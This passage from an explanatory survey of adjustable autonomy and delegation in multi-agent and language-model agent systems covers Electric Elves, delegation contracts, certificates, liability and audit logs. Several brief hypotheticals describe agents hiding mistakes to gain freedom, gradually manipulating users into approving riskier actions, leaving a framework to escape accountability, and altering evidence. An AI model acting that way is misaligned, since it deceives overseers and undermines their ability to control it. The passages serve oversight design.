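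The next version planned a sequence of transfers in advance. In Scerri and colleagues' notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. The letter D stands for a change of plan that gains time, such as postponing the meeting. If the agent waits until time T before taking over, the expected value of the sequence is:

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_H(t) − W(t)) dt + (chance of no answer by T) × (Q_A(T) − W(T))

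Here P(t) is the probability density of the human answering at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected qualities of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the penalty for keeping everyone waiting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user's decision is worth 10 and there is a 60% chance of an answer within five minutes. Waiting loses 0.5 on average if the user answers in that time and 1 if not. Postponing the meeting loses another 2 but raises the total chance of an answer to 90%, with no further loss from waiting.

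| Plan | Value if the agent's decision is worth 4 | Value if it is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once (A) | 4.0 | −10.0 |
| Ask, then decide (H(5)A) | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Ask, postpone, ask again, then decide (H(5)DHA) | 7.9 | 6.5 |

Postponing adds only 1.0 when the agent's own decision would be fairly good, but 5.2 when it would probably be a serious mistake. Scerri and colleagues show that no single sequence is best in all circumstances, much like Martin and Barber's finding about frameworks.

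About ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. The new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the first. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison in a research group that included the system's designers.

Friday can take a decision back from a user who doesn't respond, much as a radar agent can leave a master that doesn't respond. But Friday takes back only that one decision, and the user keeps the same authority over the next.

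Users also wanted to control when these transfers happened, so Scerri and colleagues let them set constraints. A user could forbid Friday from moving a meeting to lunchtime, or from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. Friday then rejected any action that might break a constraint or lead to breaking one later. Unlike a penalty, a constraint could not be outweighed by a large enough benefit.

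But the constraints were part of Friday's own planning, so they were only as reliable as its predictions. If Friday wrongly believed that an action could never lead to a lunchtime meeting, it might take that action. A policy enforced by the calendar software would still have blocked the booking.

### Raising and lowering autonomy

Letting an agent freely lower its own autonomy can cause problems, because the decision it gives up falls to someone else, who may be unable to make it or may not know about it. In the first version of Electric Elves, the agent Friday gave up control by asking its user, and people waited in a meeting room because the user never answered. A natural rule, that an agent needs permission to raise its autonomy but not to lower it, would not prevent this.

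Martin and Barber's protocol handles this case better, because an agent can't become a follower until another agent agrees to be its master. A sensible safety rule would also require a follower to keep that role until whoever bears the risk agrees to the change, or has agreed in advance to the conditions for leaving.

In *A dynamic measurement of agent autonomy in the layered adjustable autonomy model*, Mostafa, Ahmad and colleagues (2014) say that giving an agent complete control over its own autonomy is risky and that having people set every level by hand is inefficient. Their model instead measures the agents' autonomy and applies intervention rules to their decision-making, so that the system can guide or restrain an agent when necessary.

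A rule might lower an agent's level automatically, for example by stopping it from making payments alone if people had corrected too many of its recent ones. No person would have to change the level, and the agent couldn't change it itself. But the rule would depend on an accurate count of mistakes, and an agent that hid its mistakes would seem to deserve more freedom than one that reported them.

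*Modelling and Control of the Collaborative Behavior of Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Frasheri, 2020) leaves much more of this decision to the agents. Each agent has a "willingness to interact", which depends on its state and interests and governs how readily it asks for and gives help. A robot with a nearly empty battery, for example, might ask for help more often and offer it less. An agent that relies on another's help gives up some of its independence, so its autonomy changes with each decision to ask or assist.

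Frasheri tested the approach on two problems, tracking moving targets and covering an area with mobile sensors. In both, refusing to help probably reduces performance somewhat but does little other harm. The approach is less suitable where the agent that most needs help is too confident to ask for it.

Frasheri also combined the approach with a central mission planner. The agents handle local problems by helping one another and request a new plan from the planner as rarely as possible. This division could also help with safety if the agents settled small matters among themselves and the planner, or a person, kept control of the mission's goals.

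Another way to divide the control is to let agents change levels below a fixed ceiling, such as the one on Feng and colleagues' certificates. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) also requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level, so an agent would have to pass these tests before using a higher level.

Tests before deployment can't detect misbehaviour that starts afterwards. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes certificates that a platform would continually check against live data about the agent's behaviour. It acknowledges that the design still lacks a formal procedure for suspending a certificate in an emergency, including what the agent should do in the meantime. This gap is serious because an agent that loses its authority halfway through moving a company's files might do more harm by stopping than by finishing.

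### Authority passed along a chain

AI agents built on language models often pass work to one another. A person may ask an assistant to plan a trip, the assistant may ask a booking agent to find flights, and the booking agent may ask a third agent to pay for them. Each handover gives another agent some control, often without the person knowing.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat each handover of authority as a contract whose conditions the software checks whenever the agent tries to act. For example, an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company's network. Authority has to narrow along the chain, so no agent can pass on more than it received. They contrast these contracts with ordinary access tokens, whose contents stay fixed once issued.

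A condition can also be a time limit. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice authorizes an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and the permission then expires automatically.

A trading agent must stop when its permission expires, but a time limit on a radar framework would have the opposite effect, because the follower becomes free to act when the framework expires. The better default depends on whether doing nothing is safe. It usually is for a trader, but not for an aircraft that has to avoid another.

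*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a more complete system of this kind. Agents with a poor record would face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while those with a good record would work with little intervention. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the software would cancel its permissions throughout the chain. The levels would therefore change during operation, as Barber and Martin wanted, but the agents wouldn't choose the changes.

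Tomašev and colleagues also want "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions an agent may give to others. An agent may be able to do a task but not to judge who else can. It might then have to consult an outside verifier before handing the task on.

Under their proposal, an agent that abandons a task may also have to pay the difference if its replacement charges more. An agent that agreed to do a job for 100 and left it to a replacement that charged 130 would pay 30. Agents would deposit money in advance, so the penalty would work even on an agent that ignored it when making decisions. But the price of a replacement may be far smaller than the damage done by leaving.

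Tomašev and colleagues propose this design but don't test it. They point out some of its weaknesses, including that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks.

### Working out who was responsible

When levels change during a task, an investigator needs to know who had control at the relevant time. A timestamped log of (D, G, C) assignments would help.

Suppose agent a₁ is choosing frequencies for itself, a₀, and a₂. Agent a₀ leaves to choose its own frequency, but its message to a₁ gets lost. After a₀ moves to frequency 7, a₁ orders a₂ to move there too, and the interference hides a real target.

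The logs would show that a₂ had no part in the decision and was required to obey. They would also show that a₀ and a₁ disagreed about who controlled a₀'s frequency. In a₀'s log, a₀ would be working alone from 9:40, while in a₁'s log, a₁ would still be in command.

The logs wouldn't show which agent chose frequency 7 first, why a₀ left, or that its message got lost. Those facts would have to come from records of the agents' orders, estimates and messages.

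Other arrangements would leave different gaps in the log. After a decision by consensus, the log would list every member of D but not who proposed the plan or voted against it. It would also omit any misleading reports that influenced the decision and any approval by a person.

Some changes of control would not appear in the log. Feng and colleagues ask how an agent with aims contrary to its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The log would show the same framework throughout because the user would remain the approver, even though the user no longer had much influence over what the agent did.

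A deeper problem with free exit is that the log could almost never show that an agent had exceeded its authority, however bad the outcome. Under the 2006 rule, an agent that wants to act alone can first leave its framework, giving itself full authority over its goal. The log will then record that it had this authority when it acted.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) avoids this by defining what an agent is allowed to do separately from how the agent decides to act. It represents delegation as a graph in which each link carries goals, context, authority and accountability from one party to another. It treats an action outside the granted authority as a violation, and a poor choice within that authority as a loss to be traced to a cause such as bad information or poor coordination. If the navy had authorized a₀ to leave after ten minutes of silence, an investigator could check the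 log to see whether a₀ had waited that long.

Ibrahim and Li would add a faithful record of every event that affects authorization. If it included refused requests, this record would show when an agent had repeatedly tried to exceed its permissions, which a log of frameworks would not. Software outside the agents should keep the record so that an agent that broke the rules could not alter the evidence.

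*Who is the 'I' in AI?* separates ownership from delegation because even a complete record of what the agents did wouldn't show which person should be held accountable for it. Ownership ties an agent to an accountable person, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. If Alice's agent lost money, the changes in its permissions would help explain the loss, but Alice would still own the agent.

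Ownership becomes less helpful when agents with different owners work together. If one navy's agent, a₀, obeyed another navy's agent, a₁, the agent that acted and the agent that decided would have different owners. The two navies would do well to agree on who was liable before letting one agent command the other.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest making each agent answerable for the whole task it accepts, including any part it passes on. If A hires B and B hires C, A can hold B liable for C's mistake, and B can seek compensation from C. For long chains they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for new authority.

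An agent can bear liability in this way only if it has a deposit to lose or an owner who will pay. Asking a person for authority doesn't necessarily make it fair to blame them for the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into these chains merely to absorb liability for outcomes they can't control. An officer who approved a framework at 9:00 and had no way to learn of the change at 9:40 would be in that position.
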